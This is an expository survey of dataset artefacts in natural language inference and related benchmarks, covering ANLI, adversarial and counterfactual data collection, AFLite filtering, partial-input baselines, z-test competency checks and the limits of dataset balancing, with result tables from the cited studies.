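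But their figures also suggest that ANLI has artefacts of its own. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scores 29.4% on round 2 and 32.2% on round 3, no better than guessing. A hypothesis-only model also trained on ANLI and FEVER scores 13 and 10 points above chance on the same rounds. The ANLI writers seem to have left new patterns in their hypotheses, and the full model could have got much of its improvement on these two rounds from those patterns.

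### What ANLI did for the older tests

Nie and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, trained with and without ANLI, on the hard subset of SNLI and on the six stress tests by Naik and colleagues. For stress tests with two versions, the table shows the version whose items come from the same genres as MNLI's training data.

| Test | SNLI, MNLI and FEVER | The same plus ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, hard subset | 84.5% | 84.7% |
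| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Length mismatch | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Spelling errors | 86.2% | 86.3% |

The paper describes ANLI as particularly useful for antonyms, numbers, negation and word overlap, but this comparison supports the claim only for antonyms and numbers. ANLI made almost no difference on the hard subset of SNLI, where RoBERTa trained without ANLI was already about 12 points ahead of the best model from 2018.

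The large gain on numbers probably reflects what ANLI's writers chose to write about. In a sample of 500 items from each round, 38% of those from round 1 and 32% of those from round 2 involved numerical or quantitative reasoning, mostly about dates and ages. Because the numerical test has artefacts, the score of 80.6% isn't strong evidence that the model can do arithmetic. But ANLI was not designed for that test and doesn't use its templates, so the gain is real transfer to another test, whatever the model learned.

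### One round or twenty

ANLI has no control group of people who wrote hypotheses about the same passages without trying to fool a model. For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with a comparable control group. Workers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers. The researchers randomly assigned workers to try to fool BERT, to try to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same articles and received the same base pay, but workers trying to fool a model also earned a bonus for each question it got wrong.

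For each target model, Kaushik and colleagues then made three training sets with the same number of questions about each article. One contained only questions that had fooled the model, one was a random sample of everything the adversarial group had written, and one came from the group that wrote without a model. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each of the sets for BERT, which had about 11,300 questions each.

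| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Any question from the adversarial group | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial test (against RoBERTa) | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| BioASQ | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |

Adversarial data helped on the first two tests, which other researchers had built adversarially. It hurt on the other four, and the questions that had fooled BERT hurt more than the random sample. The full study covers twelve existing datasets. On nine of them, BERT itself did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones.

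The kinds of questions the workers wrote may explain why. Out of 1,130 validation questions, the ordinary group wrote 148 that began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial sample and 50 among those that fooled BERT. Questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 182 to 159. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so the workers asked about them less and tried questions more likely to fool it. A model trained on their questions therefore sees fewer examples of question types that are common in ordinary tests.

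Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few, so they ran twenty. To make this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs, from books on Project Gutenberg, and had workers write 550 hypotheses about them in each round. One group worked without a model, a second tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one retrained after every round. For the test, NLI researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same paragraphs without a model.

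Ordinary data gave the best accuracy on this test after each of the first four rounds. Accuracy with ordinary data then levelled off, and the adversarial data overtook it. After twenty rounds, the model trained on data from the third group reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that ordinary data gave roughly 79%. Crowd workers scored 93.2%, so the better model was still below human level on ten paragraphs, even with about 700 examples for each.

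Some of the advantage was specific to the model that the writers had been trying to fool. A different model, ALBERT, scored 83.1% when Wallace and colleagues trained it on the ordinary hypotheses and 85.8% when they trained it on those from the third group, a difference of 2.7 points.

Differences in design explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, against a fixed model, and adversarial data was also worse at first in the study by Wallace and colleagues. Retraining the target model can't fully explain the difference, because the group whose target never changed also beat the ordinary writers after twenty rounds. The number of examples per passage probably matters too. Kaushik and colleagues trained on about three questions per article, so ordinary writers had hardly begun to repeat themselves. When people write hundreds of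 hypotheses about one paragraph, those who aren't trying to fool a model run out of new ideas sooner. Wallace and colleagues found that the third group's hypotheses were longer (12 words on average, compared with 10) and contained more distinct word pairs.

The studies also differed in what they tested. The twenty rounds improved performance on new hypotheses about paragraphs from the model's training data, whereas most of the tests in the question-answering study came from unfamiliar sources. When Wallace and colleagues tested on HANS and MNLI, the models from all three groups did about as well as the starting model. So neither study found that adversarial data generally improves performance on other kinds of test.

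The two studies still differ on whether adversarial data does harm, probably because they trained their models differently. Wallace and colleagues continued training a model that had already learned from SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, and they used every hypothesis that passed the label check, including those that had not fooled the model. In their main comparison, on question answering, Kaushik and colleagues used adversarial questions alone. When they instead added the new questions to 23,100 ordinary ones, adversarial data matched new ordinary data on more of the tests. A model apparently needs ordinary examples as well, because adversarial writers have no reason to supply them.

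### Changing one thing at a time

Workers can also produce new data by editing old examples. In counterfactually augmented data, they make the smallest change that gives an example a different label. For example, the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts the premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise". Changing the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" makes the label entailment, and changing it to "The man wears bifocals" makes the label neutral. The word "man" is in all three versions, so a model can't use it to predict the label and has to rely on the words that changed.

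These edits come from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. The researchers borrow from the study of causes the idea that a pattern is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. Editors change only what the label depends on, which should break the link between the label and everything else.

The bifocals example also has a weakness, because "no" still occurs only in the contradiction. Editing the premise to describe a man without glasses would make "The man has no glasses" an entailment, so "no" would appear with both labels. Kaushik and colleagues took about 1,700 SNLI pairs for training and had workers make four new versions of each, two by changing the hypothesis and two by changing the premise.

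BERT, trained on the original pairs, lost more than 30 points on pairs with an edited premise. After training on both originals and edits, it did much better on all the test sets. A hypothesis-only model had classified 69% of the original pairs correctly, but one trained on the combined data was hardly better than guessing. The edits had therefore removed most of the clues to the label in the hypotheses alone. However, workers had produced the edited test pairs in the same way as the edited training pairs, so BERT's improvement on them is like its improvement on HANS after training on HANS-like examples.

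In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) changed the comparison by testing on MNLI, which nobody had edited, and by keeping the amount of data equal. They trained one RoBERTa model on the 8,300 originals and edits, another on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and a third on just the 1,700 originals. Adding the edits gave better results than the originals alone, but no better than the same number of ordinary pairs. Since other work had found that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in collecting edits as training data.

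On the negation stress test, the model trained on the edited data did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, even though its training data included those originals and about 6,600 other examples. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They also found that the edited dataset was less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one.

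### The features nobody edited

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why minimal edits can backfire. In one example, a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is an entailment, but it becomes a contradiction when a worker changes "eating" to "drinking". Every other word, including "two", now appears equally often with both labels. A simple word-counting model would therefore put all its weight on the verb and none on the number, and would fail when somebody changes "two children" to "three children".

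Their mathematical version uses a linear model, which adds up weighted features to predict a label *y* of +1 or −1. Suppose that an irrelevant feature *x* has an average value of *m* when the label is +1 and −*m* when it is −1. In the original data, the average of *y* · *x* is therefore *m*, and the model can use the feature to predict the label. An edit reverses the label but leaves *x* alone, so in the edited copies the average is −*m*. Over both halves of the data, the link disappears:

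average of *y* · *x* = ½ · *m* + ½ · (−*m*) = 0

If the edits change all the relevant features, the model gives *x* no weight and relies only on those features. But the same calculation gives no weight to a relevant feature that nobody edited. If the label depends on both the verb and the number, and workers only ever change the verb, the model gives the number no weight, as it would an artefact. Joshi and He show that when the edited features carry too little of the useful information, the model can end up worse than it would have been without any edits.

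To test whether this happens with real data, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones, and the baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. Each column of the table is a test set made from a single type of edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
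|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Short phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on a narrow type of edit raised scores on that type by four or five points but lowered them on the others. The largest drop was on negation, where the model trained on insertions scored 14 points below the baseline. Training on phrase replacements, a broader category that includes many word replacements, caused much smaller drops.

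This also helps to explain Huang and colleagues' result. Joshi and He found that training on edits gave higher accuracy on MNLI than training on ordinary pairs only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. More ordinary data brings in more of the relevant features, but more edits mostly repeat the same kinds of change. When they kept the total at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types, accuracy on MNLI rose. The effect of the edits also depended on the model. BERT scored about the same on MNLI after training on the SNLI edits (60.2%) as after training on ordinary pairs (59.7%), but RoBERTa, the better model, scored 70.0% after the edits and 73.8% after ordinary pairs. RoBERTa could apparently already learn from ordinary SNLI much of what the edits were supposed to teach.

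Joshi and He also confirmed the suspicion about negation. Hypotheses with a negation word were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the originals. People who edit examples seem to use the same strategies as people who write them. On MNLI items that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs. Word overlap with the premise was also a stronger sign of entailment in the edited data.

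One response is to stop requiring minimal edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely while reversing their sentiment. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers on reviews from the same source and on other kinds of text, and in some settings it beat training on human edits. This fits Joshi and He's explanation, although sentiment is an easier case than inference because many words in a review express the same opinion.

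### Counterfactuals from language models

Large language models have made edits much cheaper. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first ranked the word pairs in SNLI hypotheses that best predict each label. "Nobody is", for instance, occurs 1,784 times with the label "contradiction" and never with another. For hypotheses containing the top-ranked pairs, GPT-5 mini then edited the premise to change the label. One premise described two boys jumping on a trampoline, and the hypothesis was that the boys are outside. The edited premise put the trampoline inside. Two language models checked the results, and Román Jaimes discarded any example on which they disagreed.

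The hypothesis stays the same, so each suspicious phrase now appears equally often with a different label. This deals with the negation problem in the human edits. The method also guards against forgetting by including ordinary pairs in training. In each pass, ELECTRA-small trained on 14,631 originals, their 14,631 edited partners and a new random sample of 29,262 ordinary pairs.

The main measure was consistency, the percentage of cases in which the model gets both the original and its edited partner right. It rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI items was 88.4%, one point below the model's score before the repair. But the 468 test cases came from the same pipeline as the training data, with word pairs ranked by the same method and the same language model as editor. The result shows that a small model can learn to handle this kind of edit with little loss of accuracy on ordinary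 items. It doesn't address Joshi and He's objection about the kinds of change an editor leaves out, which would require a test from a different source.

Language models can also make the edits when the trained model is already in use. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) have a second model rewrite each input so that the shortcut feature takes a different value, and take a weighted average of the main model's predictions over the rewritten versions. Without retraining, their best method performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut was balanced. Someone still has to know which shortcut to vary. The right weights also depend on the training data, so estimating them from the model itself requires further assumptions.

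### When the new data brings its own artefact

All these methods assume that people can add data without adding a new pattern. Compton and Zhang (2023), in *When More is Less*, found an exception in medical imaging, where nobody had written or edited the data. They trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays, using combinations of four public datasets and nine diagnostic labels. In 43% of the settings, a model trained on data from two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group of cases that the model handles worst, across both hospitals) than one trained on data from a single hospital.

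The cause is a link between hospital and disease that exists only in the combined data. X-rays carry visual traces of the hospital that took them. Suppose a disease is present in 30% of the images from one hospital and 5% of those from another. A model trained only on the first hospital's images can't use these traces to predict disease, because they are the same in every image. Once the second hospital's images are added, recognising the hospital becomes an easy way to guess the diagnosis. The model will then tend to miss sick patients at the second hospital and raise false alarms at the first.

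The added images had made the training data more similar to the test data, which usually improves results. Checking the new dataset for artefacts before adding it would not have revealed the problem, because each hospital's data could be sound on its own. Balancing the combined data removed the link and improved the results in some cases, but Compton and Zhang found that it did not always work.

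## Can filtering remove the artefacts from a dataset?

Adding data can introduce new artefacts. Adversarial filtering instead drops or replaces the examples that a model can answer from superficial patterns, without anyone having to identify those patterns first.

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method to build *SWAG*, a test of common sense. Each question gives the start of a video caption, such as a woman taking a seat at a piano on stage, and four possible continuations. In the right one she sets her fingers on the keys, and in one of the wrong ones she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The right answers mostly came from real captions and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model might succeed just by recognising machine-written text.

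To prevent this, Zellers and colleagues generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption and searched for the most convincing. In each round, they trained simple classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones, using only stylistic clues such as length and word choice. In the rest of the data, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers easily rejected with ones the classifiers found more plausible. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the questions. People answered 88% of them correctly, while the best NLI models scored below 60%.

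BERT appeared about two months after SWAG and scored 86% on it. SWAG's successor, HellaSwag (2019), used a variant of the same procedure. The first models scored 47% on HellaSwag, and a later one scored 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, list six datasets with this history and call it an arms race between datasets and models. The high scores show that a dataset can be hard for one generation of models but not for the next. They don't prove that the later models had found new artefacts, since a better model may also know more about what people do in everyday situations.

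### AFLite

SWAG's procedure needs a large supply of replacement endings and retrains its classifiers in every round. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, only deletes examples, so researchers can apply it to a dataset that already exists. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced it. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part. Use the model to turn every other example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
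2. Split the examples at random into a training part of *m* examples and a test part. Train a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted numbers from the embedding, and record its predictions on the test part. Do this *n* times with new splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score:

   score = correct predictions for the example / all predictions for the example

4. Of the examples that score at least τ, remove the *k* with the highest scores, or all of them if there are fewer than *k*.
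5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than *k* examples reach τ or only *m* examples remain.

The classifiers never make predictions about examples they trained on, so if an example scores highly, they must have learned how to answer it from other examples.

Five invented NLI pairs show how this works. The embedding is a single number that records whether the hypothesis contains "not". A classifier can therefore learn only that "not" means contradiction and its absence means entailment, or the reverse. It learns whichever rule fits more of its training examples. In this example, *m* = 3, *k* = 1 and τ = 0.75, and the classifiers cover every possible split.

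| Pair | Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A man is eating lunch. | The man is not eating. | Contradiction | 1 | Removed |
| B | A dog runs across a field. | The dog is not moving. | Contradiction | 1 | 1 |
| C | Two girls swim in a lake. | The girls are in the water. | Entailment | 1 | 1 |
| D | A woman sings on stage. | The woman is making a sound. | Entailment | 1 | 1 |
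| E | A boy is asleep. | The boy is not awake. | Entailment | 0 | 0 |

There are ten ways to choose three training pairs out of five, and each pair is in the test part in four of them. Any three pairs include at least two that fit the rule "not means contradiction", so every classifier learns that rule. The rule always gets A, B, C and D right and E wrong, so those four pairs tie for the top score. AFLite removes one of them, say A. In the second round, the classifiers learn the same rule from the remaining four pairs. If AFLite now removes C, three pairs remain and it stops. The word "not" then appears in one contradiction (B) and one entailment (E), so it no longer predicts the label.

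The result depended on how AFLite broke the ties. If it had removed A and B, all the remaining pairs would have been entailments. AFLite scores each example only on how predictable it is and does not keep the labels balanced.

Sakaguchi and colleagues used AFLite to build WinoGrande, a set of questions about which of two people or things a word refers to. Crowd workers wrote the questions in pairs, with one changed word that reverses the answer. In one pair, William can climb only beginners' walls and Jason climbs advanced ones because he is "very weak" or "very strong". AFLite removed both versions because the negative word, "weak", matches the person described negatively, and the positive word, "strong", matches the other. A list of suspicious words would be unlikely to reveal this pattern, because it lies in how the parts of a sentence relate to each other.

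They ran AFLite on 47,000 questions with *n* = 64, *m* = 10,000, *k* = 500 and τ = 0.75, and 12,282 questions remained. About a third of these had lost their partner. The pairing protected against artefacts because the two questions in a pair had nearly the same sentence but different answers, so the filter partly undid one safeguard while adding another. People answered 94% of the questions correctly, compared with 79.1% for the best model, but by 2020 another model had reached 90%, according to Schwartz and Stanovsky's list.

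### What the filter did to SNLI

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to several well-known datasets. They made three filtered versions of SNLI, one each with embeddings from ESIM, BERT and RoBERTa, in increasing order of model strength. They filtered both the training data and the test items. The table also includes a random subset of the training data, the same size as the smallest filtered version, because a model trained on less data might do worse anyway.

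| | All of SNLI | Random subset | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |
| ESIM | 88.7% | 86.0% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
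| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa lost 30 points on the version filtered with its own embeddings, while people lost about 10. The smaller training set explains only about four points of RoBERTa's drop. RoBERTa had scored higher than people on the original items but scored 15 points lower than them on the filtered ones.

AFLite's repeated filtering also matters. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of examples in a single pass, using one model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%. On filtered versions of MNLI and QNLI (a dataset made from SQuAD's questions), RoBERTa's score fell from over 90% to 66.2% on one and 77.7% on the other, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which dataset.

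Le Bras and colleagues suggest that people's performance dropped, even though they weren't supposed to be using the artefacts, because the filter also removes examples that are genuinely easy. For example, AFLite removed a pair in which "A man smiles" follows from a premise about a smiling man in a green apron, although there is nothing wrong with the pair.

Doubtful labels may be another reason. In one pair that AFLite kept, an older gentleman is speaking at a podium, and SNLI labels the hypothesis that a man is giving a speech as "neutral". In another, a child kicks a football towards the goal, and SNLI labels the hypothesis that a player is passing the ball as a contradiction. A classifier that understood these sentences could easily predict different labels, which would give the pairs low scores and keep them in the dataset. However, when Le Bras and colleagues reversed some labels in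 an artificial dataset, AFLite removed most of those examples, so it doesn't always preserve mistakes.

The hypothesis-only scores also fell sharply, but 48.5% is still well above a third. Part of that gap may come from guessing the most common label, because the filtered data contains many more neutral pairs than contradictions.

### Filtered training data on other tests

A lower score on filtered items shows that the filter removed easy ones. To find out whether filtering also made SNLI better training data, Le Bras and colleagues tested RoBERTa on items from outside SNLI. For these tests they filtered less strictly, keeping 182,000 examples, and compared the result with a random subset of the same size. Each figure averages five training runs. The HANS rows cover only pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

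| Test | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Stress tests of antonyms and numbers | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress tests with spelling errors | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Diagnostic items on world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |

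Compared with the random subset, filtering raised accuracy by 25 to 37 points on HANS and by nearly 11 on antonyms and numbers. It made little difference on spelling errors and slightly lowered accuracy on world knowledge. Compared with the full dataset, the gains on HANS were only 6 to 18 points, and most of the other differences were within two or three points. So with filtering, RoBERTa learned about as much from a third of the data as from all of it, and more about the constructions in HANS.

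The results on HANS leave out the pairs whose hypothesis does follow from the premise, so they don't rule out that the model had merely become less likely to answer "entailment", as sometimes happened after training on HANS-like examples. The constituent result also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

Le Bras and colleagues also fine-tuned both SNLI models on ANLI. The model trained first on filtered data scored 65.1% on the first round, compared with 58.5% for the other, and led by 0.8 and 2.7 points on the later rounds. They ran each model only once and did not include a random subset in this comparison.

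The filter helped less with images. Le Bras and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult images from outside that collection. It scored 10.4% after training on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 20.6% after training on everything. Discarding 60% of the images lowered the score far more than filtering raised it. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that discarding data harms language models less because they have already learned so much from pre-training.

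### Hard for which model?

One objection to adversarial filtering is that it only produces data that is hard for the model doing the filtering. AFLite keeps the examples that classifiers using RoBERTa's embeddings get wrong, so RoBERTa's low score on them is partly a result of how they were selected. The SNLI results support this objection, as RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the data filtered with ESIM and only 62.6% on the data filtered with its own embeddings.

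But this objection is too strong. Filtering SNLI with ESIM, a much weaker model than RoBERTa, still lowered RoBERTa's score by 13.7 points. Filtering with RoBERTa also made the data harder for BERT and ESIM, which both scored lower on it than RoBERTa did. Filtering seems to make data harder for models about as strong as the filter or weaker, and somewhat harder for stronger ones. But the data may become easy once a much stronger model appears, as SWAG did.

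A filtered benchmark is therefore useful for measuring progress only for a limited time. Results on other tests are better evidence that the filter removed artefacts, because nobody chose the items in HANS according to what RoBERTa gets wrong. So a filter can improve training data even if its own test set later becomes easy.

### What a partial-input test can't detect

A dataset can contain artefacts even if no model can beat chance from the hypothesis alone. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two datasets to show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. In the first, they copied every SNLI hypothesis three times, once with each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A model that sees only the hypothesis can't beat chance, because each hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels, but a model that also sees the premise can read the answer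 from it.

Testing the premise on its own would expose that trick, so the second dataset hides the label in both sentences. A code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together determine the answer:

| Code word in the premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
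| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so a model given only one of the sentences scores at chance. A model given both can learn the nine combinations and label every pair correctly without doing any inference.

SNLI contains no code words, but Feng and colleagues looked for a milder version of the same problem. Their BERT classifier scored 70.1% when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. The extra 4.5 points amount to 15% of the items that the classifier had got wrong using the hypothesis alone, which the usual method would call "hard". In one of these, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the extra word is "camera". BERT correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras.

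Feng and colleagues count this as an artefact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That is debatable, since people often smile at cameras, and for some items the last noun of the premise may be what the hypothesis mentions. Some of the 15% may therefore come from real, though incomplete, information about the premise. Whatever the exact figure, a failed partial-input test rules out only the patterns that one model could find in one part of the input.

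This explains part of SWAG's history, because several of its filtering classifiers used only the second sentence. AFLite is less vulnerable because its embeddings come from the whole example and can represent relations between the two sentences. It can still miss any pattern that a linear classifier can't detect from those embeddings.

Even when a model can predict the label from part of the input, models given the full input may not rely on the same cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether models that judge AI agents' failures rely on a cue by moving only that cue in the record of an agent's actions and leaving the error in place. Any change in the judge's answer must then come from the cue. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger proposed in 2022 using edited examples to investigate the same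 question for NLI.

### A stricter standard for clean data

Filtering needs some standard for what counts as an artefact. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict one. In a competency problem, no single feature of the input carries any information about the label. With three labels, every word should appear equally often with each of them:

p(label | word) = 1/3

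This applies even to words that seem legitimately informative. Film reviews containing "amazing" are mostly positive, but a competent reader wouldn't decide from that word alone, because the review might say "not amazing" or use the word sarcastically. Gardner and colleagues argue that meaning depends on how words combine, so a test of language understanding should make individual words uninformative.

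Their mathematics shows why people rarely produce data like this. Suppose that sentences containing "amazing" are equally likely to be positive or negative, but that a writer who thinks of a negative one rejects it with probability *r* and starts again. For every positive sentence that the writer keeps, there will be 1 − *r* negative ones. The share of positive sentences is therefore

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

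If the writer rejects one in five negative sentences, *r* is 0.2 and the share is about 56%. Collecting more data from the same writer will give a more precise measurement of that 56%, but won't bring it down to 50%. Adding writers helps if their habits cancel out, but not if they have all read the same instructions or share the same assumptions.

To decide whether an imbalance is larger than chance would produce, Gardner and colleagues use a z-test. It compares a word's observed share with one label, p̂, to the share p₀ that it should have, and takes into account the number of times *n* that the word appears:

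z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

If a word appears 900 times in a dataset with three equally likely labels, we would expect 300 of those appearances to be in examples labelled "neutral". If the actual count is 390, the observed share is 390/900 = 0.433, and p₀ is 0.333. The denominator is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 900) = 0.0157, so z = 0.1/0.0157, or about 6.4.

SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and if researchers test them all, some will look unusual by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a much stricter threshold than for a single test, a z of roughly 5. The word in the example exceeds this threshold, but a word with the same share and only 90 appearances would have a z of 2.0 and fall below it. Pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues used to find SNLI's artefacts, gives both words the same score because it depends only on the share.

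The z-test finds many more artefacts in SNLI than the earlier lists did, including ordinary words. "For" and "to" have the highest scores for "neutral". "There" has the highest score for "entailment", and "near" is also in the top five for that label. To test whether such words influence a model, Gardner and colleagues gave an NLI model one word at a time, with nothing else in either sentence. Compared with the 50 lowest-scoring words for each label, the 50 highest-scoring words raised the model's probability for that label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

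The test also becomes more sensitive as a dataset grows. For a word with 90,000 appearances, a share of 34.1% instead of 33.3% would cross the threshold. A high z is therefore strong evidence of an imbalance but a poor measure of how much harm the imbalance does.

Gardner and colleagues then used the z-test to check Dataset Cartography, a 2020 filtering method that tracks a model's confidence in each example during training and keeps the "ambiguous" ones, where confidence varies most. The ambiguous part of SNLI had far fewer words above the threshold than a random sample of equal size. The filter reduced mild imbalances as well as extreme ones.

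The test gave mixed results on edited data. In theory, editing removes imbalances if changing a word reverses the label about half the time. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, changing a typical word reversed the label a little under half the time, and almost all words ended up balanced. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the words were as unbalanced as before. If an editor turns every bad review into a good one by adding words like "amazing", those words remain associated with positive reviews.

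### Generating data and then filtering it

Filtering by single words can remove a lot of useful data. Nearly all SNLI hypotheses that contain "nobody" are contradictions, so a filter strict enough to balance the word across labels would leave almost no examples of it. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) make up for such losses in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* by generating new examples before they filter.

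They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model, to write a premise, a label and a matching hypothesis. They then used a separate NLI model to discard pairs when its confidence in the label was too low. Finally, they applied z-filtering, which builds the new dataset batch by batch. After each batch, it uses z-scores to list the features most strongly tied to each label in the data accepted so far. It then rejects any new example that has a feature listed for its label. The features include single words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model.

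At first the filter rejected about 85% of the pairs generated from SNLI, because GPT-2 had learned the dataset's artefacts. Wu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 further to lower the probability of the words that had caused rejections. They then trained BERT on several combinations of original and generated data.

| BERT's training data | Examples | SNLI | SNLI, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
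| Original | 549,000 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Original, plus filtered new pairs | 1,142,000 | 90.7% | 81.8% |
| Both filtered separately, then combined | 933,000 | 88.1% | 82.8% |
| Original filtered, then new pairs filtered to fit it | 928,000 | 88.1% | 82.8% |

Filtering the original data as well as the new pairs raised accuracy on the hard subset by 2.5 points and lowered it on ordinary SNLI by about the same amount. Leaving the original data intact avoided the loss but produced a smaller gain. As in the study of tables, some of the accuracy lost on ordinary items may have come from artefacts.

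Wu and colleagues also report gains of up to 13.3 points on tests of syntactic shortcuts such as HANS, and up to 4.2 points on average across a collection of adversarial tests. The 4.2-point gain is the best evidence of transfer, because the filter works directly on hypothesis-only predictions and word overlap. Improvement on the hard subset and HANS therefore shows only that the filter removed the artefacts its designers had listed.

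### Too little balancing and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some artefacts and improve a model, but argue that it can't remove them all. Their first example is a tiny dataset for judging sentiment:

| Training text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the data meets the standard for a competency problem. A model could learn what "not" does to the word after it, or it could memorise the four word pairs. If it has learned that "very good" is always positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Balancing single words has left an artefact in the pairs, and balancing the pairs could leave one in longer phrases.

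Their second example shows what happens if researchers keep going. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither input predicts the label on its own, but a model can learn the rule from the four possible combinations:

| First input | Second input | Label | Label of the copy that balances the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
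| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Balancing the pairs as well requires adding a copy of each row with the opposite label. Each input then appears equally often with each label, so there is nothing left to learn. In the same way, a text dataset balanced for every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text, contains no information about the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing between these extremes removes every artefact and keeps the meaning.

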